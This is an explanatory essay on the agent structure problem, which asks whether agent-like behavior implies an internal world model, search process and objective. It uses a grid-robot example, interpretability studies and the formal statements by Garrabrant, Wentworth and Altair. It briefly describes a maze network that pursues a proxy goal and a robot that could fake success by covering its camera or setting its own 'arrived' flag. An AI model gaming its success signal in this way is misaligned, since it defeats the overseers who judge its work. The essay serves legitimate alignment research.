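# Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like structure? The agent structure problem

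## The question and the basic terms

The agent structure problem is an open question in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that tries to define agents mathematically. Some systems steer many different environments toward the same small set of outcomes. The question is whether such a system must contain something that predicts how the world will respond to its actions, something that searches for a plan, and something that represents the outcome it steers toward. Scott Garrabrant raised the question in a short post in 2019, and John Wentworth took it up in 2022 in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. Dovetail, a research group now working on the problem, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" on its page *Agent structure problem*. Researchers suspect that agent-like behavior usually comes with agent-like structure, but they have not agreed on a mathematical statement of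 this idea.

People ask this question because tests are finite. Testing a machine shows only what it does on the inputs tried, while its internal structure determines what it does on all the others. If good performance on many tests guaranteed a certain structure, test scores would be evidence about how the machine behaves in untested situations.

Experiments with mazes show how wide the gap can be. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained a neural network to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the network still went to that corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a similar network and found that it went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. Because the cheese had been in or near the corner during training, the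 network's success there gave an observer almost no way to predict which it would do.

A simpler machine will serve for the basic terms: a robot that must reach a marked square on a grid.

### The loop between policy and environment

Alex Altair's 2024 essay *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes the setting as a loop with two halves, an environment and a policy. On each turn the environment emits an observation. The policy takes it in, updates its own internal state and puts out an action. The action changes the environment, which emits the next observation, and so on. For the robot, the environment's state covers the walls, the robot's position and the location of the marked square. The policy's state is whatever the robot's memory holds. With s for the environment's state and m for the policy's, one turn looks like this:

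s_next = Φ_env(s, act(Φ_π(m, obs(s))))

It reads from the inside out. The sensors observe part of the grid, obs(s). Φ_π uses that observation to update the memory, act maps the updated memory to a move, and Φ_env applies the move and returns the new state of the grid.

The robot in this loop does not need to have a goal or even use its observations. A box that always outputs "north" could take its place. Altair therefore calls anything in the robot's place a "policy" and reserves "agent" for a policy with the internal structure in question.

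Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* draws the line between agent and environment around whatever the decision-maker can change at will, so a robot's motors and sensors usually count as environment even though they are part of its body. Altair's version also assumes that the policy sits outside the grid, where no action can damage or rewrite it. Real machines lack that protection, but Altair accepts the simplification to make progress possible.

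An observer judges performance by the sequence of environment states, checking whether the robot reached the marked square and on how many different grids. A robot can always find the exit of a loop-free maze without planning, just by keeping to the left wall, so success in one kind of environment is not enough. Agent-like behavior means success across many different environments.

### One function, many programs

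A policy can be described as a function or as a procedure. The function is a set of pairs, each matching a history of observations to an action. The procedure, which may be a program, a neural network or a circuit board, produces those pairs. The Dovetail note *Behavior versus structure* illustrates the difference with the expressions x + x and 2x, and with sorting algorithms. Quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list but use quite different steps. Every computable function can be computed by infinitely many programs.

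Suppose that the robot's sensors report its own position, the position of the marked square and a map, and that the grid has 10 by 10 squares and no walls. Three different programs could control the robot. The first is a table with 9,900 rows, each giving the move for one combination of robot position and marked square. The second is a compass rule that moves the robot east or west until it is in the right column, then north or south. The third searches the map for squares one move away, then two, then three, until it finds the marked square. It then takes the first step of a shortest route, going east or west first if several routes tie. All three programs make exactly the same moves on this grid.

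If a wall is added, the table has no row for the new map. The compass rule doesn't use the map, so it keeps driving the robot into the wall. The searching program finds a route around the wall.

An observer who watched only open grids could not have predicted any of this, because tests on some inputs don't determine a function's outputs on the others. Even observing a program on every grid would not show whether it searches. Someone could extend the table with a row for every possible arrangement of walls, and it would then match the searching program on every grid of that size while containing no search. The agent structure problem is mostly about this second gap, between a program's complete behavior and its internal structure.

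Real networks can also behave the same way while having different structures. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two tiny networks, one whose units feed signals back to each other in loops and one that passes the signal down a chain. Two time steps after an input arrives, their outputs have identical probabilities, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the networks apart. Recording from a single internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The equivalence is exact only at the chosen delay, so it is weaker than that of two programs that agree everywhere, but it gives a precise example of the limits of outside observation.

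Dovetail's page *Agent* explains why one might still expect behavior to reveal something about structure. Moves that succeed on one grid fail on another, so a robot that succeeds on all of them must take in information about which grid it is on and choose its moves accordingly. The page concludes that the robot must have some kind of model of its environment. That is a large step, because the argument only establishes that the robot uses information. The compass rule also uses information (the direction of the marked square), and it would be generous to call that a model of the environment. Much of the work on the problem tries to find conditions under which this inference is valid.

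### The vocabulary of decision problems

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of a task in which the decision-maker can see everything relevant. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. The state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, which Sutton and Barto call the Markov property. For a robot on a grid, the state can be just its square if only position matters, but it must also include the battery charge if each move drains the battery.

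Rewards measure how well the robot does the task. If it gets −1 for every move before it arrives, as the textbook chapter suggests for mazes, its total reward, or return, is higher the sooner it arrives. If it instead gets +1 on arrival and zero otherwise, a robot that wanders for ten thousand moves gets the same total as one that goes straight there. Discounting fixes this by reducing each reward more the later it comes.

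Most real tasks are partially observable, meaning that part of the state is hidden from the agent. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) describes this as the usual condition of agents in real environments. MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds used to train and test agents, is partially observable by default. The agent sees a square of 7 by 7 tiles in the direction it faces and cannot see through walls or closed doors (*RIDE*, 2020). A robot in such a world may see the same blank corridor twice and need to turn left one time and right the other, depending on whether it passed a marked square a minute earlier. Its policy must therefore use the history of observations, not just the latest one. Even if each observation is a single bit, there are more than a billion possible histories after thirty turns. Wentworth will not accept a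 solution to the agent structure problem that assumes an MDP with no hidden state, because everyday environments are nothing like that.

Partial observability also makes behavior harder to interpret. A robot may miss the marked square because it isn't trying to reach it, or because it is wrong about where the walls are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in a language model navigating a grid. The researchers trained probes (small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity) to recover the model's map of the grid. They then checked whether its moves made sense given that map, whether or not the map was accurate.

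Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. If the shortest route takes 8 moves and the robot takes 11, its returns are −11 against −8 and its regret is 3. In general,

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where θ is a particular grid, V is the expected return and π′ ranges over all policies. An average over many grids can hide a great deal. Suppose that the marked square lies in the top right corner on 99 grids out of 100, and score 1 for reaching it and 0 for missing it. A robot that always goes to the corner has an average regret of 0.01, which looks like near-perfect performance, and a regret of 1 on the remaining grid. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a pair of theorems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. If training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the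 best, and grids that tell the two goals apart make up no more than a share ε of the training set, then a corner-seeking policy can pass. If training instead pushes the worst-case regret to within ε of its minimum, the resulting policy is within ε of optimal on every mixture of grids from the class.

That is a strong guarantee about behavior, although only for grids in the class. It does not constrain structure, because a big enough table of the right moves has zero regret on every grid.

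A goal-conditioned policy receives its goal as an input, alongside its other inputs. *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation* (2025) uses MiniGrid tasks in which the instruction may be to go to the red ball or to go to the green one. For the robot, the goal input is the coordinates of the marked square. A robot whose wiring always sends it to the third square of the seventh row has no goal input, so an observer has to guess its goal from where it ends up. With a goal-conditioned policy, the observer can keep the grid fixed, change the goal and record how the moves change. This gives the observer far more information about the policy.

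Description length is the number of bits needed to write down a policy in some fixed language. The table for the open 10 by 10 grid has 9,900 rows, each using 2 bits to specify one of four moves, for a total of 19,800 bits. The compass rule takes fewer than a hundred characters, or under 800 bits. On a 100 by 100 grid, the table grows to about 200 million bits, while the compass rule stays the same length. A table covering every arrangement of walls on the 10 by 10 grid would need more than 10^33 rows, which no computer could store, but the searching program takes at most a page of code.

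Length is a property of programs. A function has a shortest program but no longest one, because a programmer can always add code that does nothing. Altair caps description length to exclude lookup tables from the policies under study, hoping that the remaining short policies have interesting structure. The robot example is a reason for some caution, because on open grids the compass rule is shorter than the searching program and works just as well. A cap on length would not favor search unless the grids have walls.

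### How training picks a program

A neural network is a long formula with a fixed shape and many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training rather than by hand. The robot's network takes the grid in numerical form and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. During training, the robot tries some routes, and a formula called the loss turns the results into a single number, which is lower when the robot does better. Gradient descent then calculates whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. After enough rounds of this, the robot reaches the marked square on most training grids.

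In a small enough world, a learner could keep a separate record for each state. Sutton and Barto point out that this becomes impractical when there are very many states, and that the learner then needs a formula with fewer parameters than states. With such a formula, an adjustment that improves the robot's move on one square also changes its moves on others. Training on some grids therefore affects the robot's behavior on grids it has never encountered, for better or worse.

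The basic loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs on the training grids, so two networks with the same outputs there get the same loss. Which one training produces depends on the starting values, the path gradient descent takes from there, and any extra terms in the loss, such as a penalty on large parameters. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of units that carried the answer, by overwriting those units with values from a different input and checking whether the output changed to match. The smallest group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes networks simple enough to solve with pen and paper and finds that those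 with the same outputs and the lowest possible error can still differ in their internal representations, and therefore in what a linear probe can read out and how badly noise disrupts them.

Other work finds more agreement. Earlier studies of modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, had found that networks solved the task with visibly different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single formula approximates them all. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that six different language models share a one-dimensional component that governs whether a verb agrees with its subject. These tasks are narrow and very different from moving a robot through a maze, and the agreement appears only at a fairly abstract level of description. The 30 parity networks show a similar pattern. Counting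 units divides them into three types, but all of them have some group of at most four units that carries the answer.

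## What it means to contain a world model, a search process and an objective

Dovetail's page *Agent* lists five parts of an agent: a boundary, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning or search, that uses the model and values to choose actions. Any robot on a grid has a boundary and some channels, so the open question is about the other three. Dovetail does not expect crisp divisions between them, and wants definitions under which a system can have more or less agent structure. Researchers disagree about what each part is and what it takes for a system to contain one.

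### Search and world models as separate parts

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth defines a search process as a part of a system that takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves or solves it. Nothing else passes between this part and the rest of the system, so an engineer could replace it with a different search process that has the same inputs and outputs without changing anything else.

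Wentworth makes this separation precise with a Markov blanket, a term from statistics. A set of variables B forms a Markov blanket around a part if, once an observer knows B, learning more about the outside reveals nothing more about the inside:

P(inside | B, outside) = P(inside | B)

For a search process, B consists of the goal and the plan. The equation only has to hold approximately. In Wentworth's example, cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in a brain's world model, so some physical causes cross the boundary, but the flips carry no information about what is outside.

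Wentworth's definition of search is broader than what many people picture, which is listing possible actions and checking the consequences of each. Wentworth calls that method "brute-force search". On an open 10 by 10 grid, the trip between opposite corners takes 18 moves. A brute-force program would generate all 4^18 sequences of 18 moves, about 69 billion, and check where each one ends. The robot's searching program uses breadth-first search, which visits each of the 100 squares at most once. Other route-finding programs first explore the squares that would be closest to the goal if there were no walls. Wentworth's definition covers all of these methods because it specifies only the inputs, the outputs and the boundary.

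The definition is so broad that it almost includes a table with a complete plan for every goal. Such a table also takes in a goal and returns a plan, and an engineer could isolate it as easily as any algorithm. The definition excludes it only by requiring a broad range of goals, which soon makes the table too big to build. The essay *Searching for Search* raises a related concern that researchers can point to clear examples of search but have no good account of the general class, which seems much larger than the examples suggest.

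Wentworth is less definite about the world model. He describes it as a data structure that represents the world, again behind a narrow interface. Observations update it and the search process queries it, but he calls the form of those queries "a wide-open question". The goal probably also refers to something in the model, since a search process can only have the goal "reach the marked square" if the model represents that square.

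The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model in machine learning as a learned representation of how an environment changes, which supports prediction, simulation and decisions. If the system sees only part of its environment, the model must infer the rest from past observations and actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a weaker definition, which covers the current state of the world but not the effects of actions. A robot that stores an accurate floor plan but has no information about what the command "east" does would meet this definition but not the survey's. The agent structure problem needs the stronger definition, because a search process can't plan a route without some way to work out where each move leads.

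### Four senses of "contains"

A world model, search or objective is *recoverable* from a policy if an observer can compute it from the policy's behavior alone. Recoverability depends only on the function the policy computes, so if it holds for one program, it holds for every program that computes the same function.

A variable is *decodable* if someone can read it from the system's internal states, usually by training a probe on recordings of them. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) separates decodability from a weaker property, encoding. An internal state φ(O), which depends on an observation O, encodes a variable M if the mutual information I(φ(O); M) is above some threshold, meaning that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about M. M is decodable if a chosen family of readouts, such as linear functions, can recover it to within a chosen error. A claim that M is decodable is therefore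 incomplete without the family and the error. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone with the key. Signals leaving the retina, for instance, contain information about which object is in view, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing.

Li and colleagues build their definition on decodability. If w is the state of a room, α the camera, f₁ the part of the network up to some layer and g a simple readout, then the network contains a world model at that layer if

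g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ here is a simple function that turns the real room into a floor plan. In words, reading the plan out of the network gives the same result as drawing it from the room. They add that no equally simple function should be able to get the plan directly from the camera image, and that none should be able to get it from the network's output. Without the condition on the input, a probe can give a network credit for something that was already in the data. Simple counts of which words occur near each other, for example, already contain a rough linear model of facts such as which city is the capital of which country.

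Something is *causally used* if changing the internal state that holds it changes the behavior in the predicted way. The change has to be the predicted one because a state can affect behavior without being used for the information it holds. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a map of Toronto, which a person might use to find their way or to soak up spilled milk. Similarly, if an experimenter overwrites part of a robot's memory and the robot starts spinning in circles, the memory affected its behavior, but perhaps not as a map. If the experimenter writes in a wall that doesn't exist and the robot walks around the empty spot, the robot is using the memory as a map. Li and colleagues cite a real case, a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive. When researchers fixed this neuron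 at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* defines use differently, by whether the distribution of outputs changes when M itself is set to different values. For a robot, that could mean moving the marked square and watching whether the robot follows it. A lookup table would pass this test, so it is a test of behavior. A test of structure has to change the system's internals while keeping the world fixed.

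Finally, something is *modular* if a distinct part of the system holds it and interacts with the rest only through a narrow interface. Wentworth's definitions use this sense, and he does not count results that establish only how a system behaves.

### Three programs and a wall

The three programs for the grid robot (the table of 9,900 moves, the compass rule that steps toward the marked square g, and the breadth-first search over a map) make the same moves on an open grid. An observer can recover a model of the grid from any of them. The observer puts the robot on one square, marks the square next to it and writes down the robot's move. If the move is "east", then east presumably leads from the first square to the second. The grid has 360 ordered pairs of neighboring squares, so the observer can learn where every move leads in 360 trials, except for moves off the edge. The observer can also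 recover plans by following the policy's moves on paper from any start to any goal. Both methods work on the table, although it has no entry that predicts where a move leads and no process that looks for a route.

The programs differ inside. To learn from the table what "east" does, someone would have to repeat the observer's 360 steps on its rows. The compass rule has a fact about the grid built into it, that going east increases the column number, but it has no internal state that represents walls or predicts the next square. The searching program stores the map as data. If an experimenter adds a wall to the stored map, the robot detours around it, so the program causally uses the map. The map is also modular, because the search code consults it only through one kind of query, which returns the squares one move away from a given square.

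The table has no rows for grids with walls, but the observer could repeat the trials on the other two programs with a real wall directly between the robot and the marked square. The compass rule still outputs "east", so the observer would recover a world in which east leads through the wall. The searching program's first move is to the side, which shows that the direct way is blocked.

| Program | World model | Search | Objective (square g) |
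|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Recoverable on open grids only | Plans recoverable on open grids only; no search inside | All four senses, as a copy of the input |
| Compass rule | Recoverable on open grids; wrong where there are walls | Plans recoverable on open grids; no search inside | All four senses, as a copy of the input |
| Breadth-first search | All four senses | All four senses | All four senses, as a copy of the input |

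In the last column, even the table appears to have an objective. All three programs keep the coordinates of g in memory, and overwriting them sends the robot to a different square. But this is weak evidence of an objective, because the coordinates were already in the input, and Li and colleagues' condition is meant to exclude such cases.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers another way to tell the programs apart. It requires that a representation carry information the system uses, and that the representation can be wrong. The searching program's map can be wrong, and a nonexistent wall marked on it would explain a pointless detour. The compass rule also fails at walls, but it has no internal state that falsely marks the way as clear.

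### Which senses imply which

Strictly, none of the four senses implies any other, although some come close.

The table shows that a recoverable model need not be decodable by a simple probe, causally used or modular. A causally used model need not be recoverable either. Suppose the searching program stores a penalty for entering each square and takes the route with the lowest total penalty. Raising one square's penalty from 1 to 5 makes the robot go around it, so the penalties are causally used. But a robot that stores 1 for every square makes the same moves on every grid as one that stores 2, so an observer can't recover the numbers from the moves.

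A network may not use all the information that a probe can decode from its internal states. Li and colleagues point out that an internal state can have two halves, with a world model in one half and the rest of the network reading only the other. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something like this in a network trained to count objects in an image. The network has an internal state for each patch of the image and a summary state for the whole image. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the states of the object patches with over 90% accuracy. But replacing those states with states from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer.

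In the middle layers they found the reverse. The probe read the count poorly from the object patches, but copying one object's state from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Both images contained the object, so its state must have carried information about the rest of the scene. With three or four objects, copying often moved the answer in the right direction without reaching the correct count. The middle-layer states may therefore carry only rough information about the count, in which case the probe's poor score was partly accurate.

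Causal use comes close to implying decodability when the experimenter writes a chosen value into the network. To write "wall here", the experimenter needs to know which internal state represents a wall and which represents open floor. The same mapping can be used to decode the network's state, provided that the network itself uses those states. Copying states from one run to another, as Huang and Chang did, doesn't require this mapping, so it can show that a state has an effect without showing what the state represents.

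A system can also predict well and lack a variable that would help it predict better. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, studied an environment with a hidden coefficient that a network could infer only from statistics over time, much as one might infer friction from how things slide. A network trained only to predict the next item in the sequence did not represent the coefficient anywhere Vakalis looked. Tracking it would have lowered the training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added a separate output trained to report the coefficient, the same kind of network learned it from the same data. This is an exploratory result from a single environment, but it is a reason for caution when inferring structure from nearly optimal behavior, because a nearly optimal system may lack the parts that would contribute little to its score.

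Causal use and modularity are hard to connect because systems compensate for damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped zebra finches from singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered. The sudden change disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect overstates what the region does. In mice, silencing a movement-planning area in one hemisphere only briefly disturbs the activity that prepares a movement, while silencing it in both hemispheres disrupts that activity for longer. The researchers inferred that each side can maintain the plan and restore the other. An experimenter who silenced only one side might have concluded that the area wasn't needed.

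A module can go unused. For example, a robot might have a separate map that no other part of its program queries. A system can also use a world model without keeping it in one place, or even storing it.

### A planner that never stores a model

In a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, described how to build such a system. He starts with an agent that first forms a world model and then plans with it, and assumes that both steps use some kind of gradient descent. The alternative agent starts with any plan, then repeatedly samples candidate world models, scores each one on its quality as a model, and adjusts the plan slightly to suit each candidate, giving more weight to those that score well. It never stores a best guess about the world or a probability distribution over possibilities.

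Suppose a robot on a line must stop as near as it can to a charger, and its penalty is the square of its distance from the charger. Its observations make position 2 three times as likely as position 6. A robot with separate parts computes and stores the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, then chooses the stopping point x that minimizes 0.75(x − 2)² + 0.25(x − 6)², which is x = 3. Flint's robot starts with an arbitrary x. It draws a candidate position, checks how well the candidate fits the observations, and moves x toward it in proportion to both the fit and the distance. Then it discards the candidate and draws another. On average, the moves toward 2 and toward 6 cancel at x = 3, and if the adjustments shrink over time, x settles there.

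A reader, Q Home, asked how a system can use models without creating them. Flint answered that for every agent that models and plans separately, there is one that mixes the two and arrives at the same plan in the limit. He argued that the best agents therefore need not keep them separate. Q Home then asked whether finding the good models still requires modelling separately from planning.

In the charger example, the step that checks a candidate against the observations is modelling, and a programmer could point to it in the code. But the robot doesn't store an estimate of where the charger is. Its memory contains only the current plan and a candidate about to be thrown away. Flint suspected that he could tangle the two processes further, until it would be hard to say objectively whether the algorithm formed a world model at all.

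The tangled agent in Flint's construction also generally needs more computation. If the charger robot gets a new task, such as stopping two squares short of the charger, the version with separate parts can reuse its stored probabilities, while the tangled version has to start again from the observations. Flint said it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning. He gave an example in which making a system faster leads to this separation. A computer deploys simple robots, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and deploys more like them the next day. It is hard to locate a world model or a planner in this system. To speed it up, an engineer trains a predictor of how each design will perform and searches for designs that the predictor rates highly. The faster system has a clear world model and a clear search process.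 Still, Flint suspected that separating modelling from planning is only one way to organize information for action, and that natural processes may use others.

### What an objective can range over

A search process needs an objective. The grid robot's objective might concern the state of the world (the robot is on the marked square), its observations (the camera shows a marked square underneath) or an internal variable (a flag in memory that means "arrived" is set to 1). An objective can also concern actions, as with a robot built to go north whatever happens. On ordinary grids, the objectives about the square, the camera and the flag lead to the same moves. They can lead to different moves if someone tapes a picture of a marked square over the camera, or if the robot finds a way to set its own flag.

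Wentworth suggests that goals point into the world model, but the pointer is itself an internal variable, so which kind of objective a system has depends on how its search uses the pointer. Suppose a robot's goal is to reach a certain square, and it could cover its camera with a picture that would make its model indicate it was there. If its search scores each plan by where the current model predicts the robot will be, covering the camera gains nothing, because the model predicts that the robot will still be on the wrong square. If the search scores plans by what the model will indicate afterwards, covering the camera scores as well as reaching the square.

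Behavior cannot identify a system's objective without further assumptions. Any deterministic policy π, including a lookup table, perfectly maximizes an objective that gives 1 point whenever the action after history h is π(h), and 0 otherwise. Every policy also maximizes an objective that gives the same score to everything. An observer can rule out these trivial objectives by requiring a short objective about world states, but then the conclusion depends partly on that requirement. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

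A probe of a system's internal states can't learn to read a goal that never changes, because it learns by comparing cases in which the goal differs. If a robot always heads for the third square of the seventh row, the mutual information between its internal states and its goal is zero. By the definition of encoding above, the robot doesn't encode its goal, however reliably it reaches that square.

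The goal may not be stored in any one place either. A compass rule for this fixed goal contains the numbers 7 and 3, and changing the 3 to a 4 moves the goal one square east. A table for the same goal has 99 rows, one for each square where the robot might start, and no single row specifies the goal. Moving the goal one square east means changing 18 rows, deleting one and adding another.

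## Formal statements of the conjecture

Anyone who states the conjecture has to propose definitions for its terms. Garrabrant's 2019 version is the loosest. In 2022 Thomas Kwa and Wentworth stated it with a clear premise and conclusion but without mathematics. Altair wrote his 2024 version in symbols, several of which stand for things nobody has yet defined.

### Garrabrant: somewhere in the program or its past

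Garrabrant acknowledged that his question was not well specified. He suggested that a better question is whether the vague terms can be defined so that the claim is true, useful and faithful to the original idea. He mostly thinks they cannot, but he considers the attempt worthwhile because trying to make the claim true might show researchers what they should mean by agent-like behavior.

He supposes that someone has come across a program that behaves like an agent, and concludes that agent-like architecture exists in at least one of three places: the program itself, its causal history, or the process that brought it to the observer's attention. The grid robot's table of 9,900 moves has no search inside, but whoever filled it in probably ran a search to do so. The third place covers a machine that prints all 4^9,900 possible tables with 9,900 rows, a few of which contain only good moves. The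 machine only has to count, but picking out a good table probably took something that could tell good moves from bad ones. It is disputed whether appealing to causal history answers the objection from lookup tables.

Garrabrant compares the result he wants to the idea that correlation does imply causation. Two quantities can correlate because one causes the other, because something else causes both, or because the observer looked only at cases selected by an effect of both. The three places where he looks for architecture roughly match these explanations.

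He suggests defining the architecture as a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He would accept almost any definition that makes the theorem true, which leaves two easy ways to make the theorem trivial. He points out one of them, which is to define agent-like behavior as behavior that only agent-like architecture can produce. The claim is then true by definition, and an observer would have to look inside the robot to find out whether its behavior qualified.

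The other way is to make the conclusion too broad. Suppose "world model" covers anything with mutual information about the environment, and "search" covers any process that yields information about outcomes. A robot that reaches the marked square far more often than chance must get information about the square from somewhere, so the claim holds for almost everything that works, including the table and the compass rule. It even holds for the digger wasp *Sphex*, which repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, if evolution counts as the search. Garrabrant wants a definition broad enough to include evolution. He adds that agent-likeness may come in degrees, and that evolution alone may not produce much more than the wasp's kind of behavior.

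### Kwa and Wentworth: steering far-away parts of the world

Kwa, an AI safety researcher, wrote down what he took to be the ultimate goal of Wentworth's research and offered $5,000 to anyone who could state it precisely and prove it before Wentworth did. A disproof also qualified if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement. Wentworth then wrote *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* to explain the problem in enough detail that he would be willing to judge entries for such a prize.

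The premise is that a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small part of their state space. The conclusion is that the system very likely has an internal world model and search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the size of the model, the optimization power or some similar quantity grows. If k is whichever quantity grows, the claim is

P(world model and search inside | robust steering, k) → 1 as k → ∞

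Kwa and Wentworth, unlike Garrabrant, look only inside the system. Their conclusions also don't list an objective, although a search process in Wentworth's sense takes a goal as input.

Suppose a building across town has 20 lamps, which can be on or off in 2^20 (about a million) patterns. A system that leaves every lamp off at midnight, whatever the pattern was at dusk, steers them into one state out of about a million. Wentworth explains "far away" by picturing the world as a network of variables, some of which make up the system, with Markov blankets nested in layers around the system. The system can affect the lamps only through the phone network, then the building's control box, then the switches. The more layers there are between the system and the lamps, the farther away the lamps are.

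Kwa's wording originally left out "robustly". Wentworth had always assumed this condition and added it after a reader, Thane Ruthenis, noticed it was missing. The word matters because a timer that cuts the building's power at midnight steers all 20 lamps without any world model. To steer them robustly, a system must also cope with tenants who rewire their lamps or run them on batteries. In a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Ruthenis imagines a thermostat that can hold a room at a set temperature even while a hostile civilization tries to cool it.

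Ruthenis also expects such a system to contain a world model. To control a distant point, the system must control the causal path to that point and cancel out everything else that acts on the point. Both tasks require prediction, and he defines a world model as whatever makes these predictions. That makes the conclusion broad again, because Wentworth wants a part with a narrow interface, and the need to predict doesn't show that one part does all the predicting.

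The probability also requires a distribution over systems, and neither Kwa nor Wentworth supplies one. Wentworth says only that he wants the clause mainly to allow arguments from compression. The choice of distribution can determine the result. Suppose the compass rule takes 800 bits, the searching program takes 8,000, and both succeed on open grids. If a coin toss picks each bit of a program, the compass rule is 2^7,200 times more likely to come up. Gradient descent on a large network might favor something else.

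### Altair's formalism

In early 2024, Altair led a team of six at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, to work on the problem. The project was too short for the team to find and prove a theorem, so *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sets out the objects that a theorem would need.

Altair starts from the loop between policy and environment. Let S be the set of environment states, M the set of states that the policy's memory can be in, and B = {0, 1} the set of possible observations and actions, so that each is a single bit. Then two functions describe a turn:

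env(s, a) = obs(Φ_env(s, a))

π(m, o) = act(Φ_π(m, o))

The function env takes a state s and an action a and returns the next observation. The policy π takes a memory state m and an observation o and returns an action.

The next component is a class of environments, ENV = (env_1, env_2, …). Each has its own laws and its own way of producing observations, but they all share the set S, so results can be compared across environments. For the grid robot, each arrangement of walls might be a separate environment. Altair wants a varied class, so that tricks like following the left wall don't succeed everywhere.

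There is also a class of policies, POL = (π_1, π_2, …), which should contain lookup tables, utility maximizers, approximate utility maximizers, and algorithms like those inside trained networks, including kinds nobody yet understands. Altair writes the policies as functions, but they need to be something more like programs because he later measures their length and structure.

To measure performance, he runs every policy in every environment for t turns and records the sequence of environment states. A function perf(π, t) turns the whole collection of sequences for one policy into a single number. He suggests just one requirement: if every state that one policy brings about is worse than every state that another brings about, the first policy gets the lower number. The most natural choice is expected utility, which one could write as

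perf(π, t) = Σ_j P(env_j) · U(π, env_j, t)

where U scores the states that π has reached in env_j by turn t, and P(env_j) is the weight of that environment. A finite class can have equal weights. An infinite list cannot, because equal positive weights add up to infinity and zero weights add up to zero, so Altair would give environments with short descriptions more weight.

He hopes to manage with less than a utility function, perhaps only a ranking of states from worse to better. It isn't clear how much can be done with only a ranking. If one robot does well on a first grid and badly on a second, and another robot does the opposite, a ranking doesn't settle which robot is better. Even with a utility function, a policy with high expected utility may be pursuing a different function that usually agrees with the one used to score it, as the maze network did.

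Altair then filters the policies. A threshold r on performance leaves the set

POL(t, r) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r }

Every good policy has a lookup table that behaves identically, so this set still contains tables. His cap on description length, here n bits, is meant to remove them:

POL(t, r, n) = { π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n }

With one-bit observations, a table for t turns needs a row for each history of between 1 and t bits, which makes 2 + 4 + … + 2^t = 2^(t+1) − 2 rows. Three turns need 14 rows, and each further turn roughly doubles the number. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) points out that a table grows with the number of entries even if the code for the entries is as efficient as possible. Sometimes a much shorter program makes the same moves as the table, and Altair hopes that whatever makes the compression possible will appear as structure in that program. Showing that the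 program must include search would take a separate argument.

If the cap n is less than the length of every good policy, the filtered set is empty, and any statement about all its members is trivially true. Altair therefore requires n ≥ len(π_agent), where π_agent is a policy with full agent structure. This lets some tables back in. Suppose π_agent takes 8,000 bits, n is set to that minimum, and a table uses one bit per row. A table for eleven turns takes 4,094 bits and passes, while a table for twelve turns takes 8,190 and fails. So a length cap excludes tables only when the runs are long enough.

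The set is also empty if the performance threshold r is above the highest score any policy can achieve. In three turns, for example, a policy can meet 14 different histories and answer each with one of two actions, so there are only 2^14 = 16,384 possible behaviors and at most that many scores. Altair therefore replaces r with δ, the largest allowed gap between a policy's performance and the ideal, and writes POL(t, δ, n) for the policies within δ of the ideal and no longer than n bits.

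The last object is the degree of agent structure, struct(π), a number from 0 to 1. An ideal agent has 1, a lookup table perhaps 0, and most policies something close to 0. Altair wants a function ε such that every policy in POL(t, δ, n) satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

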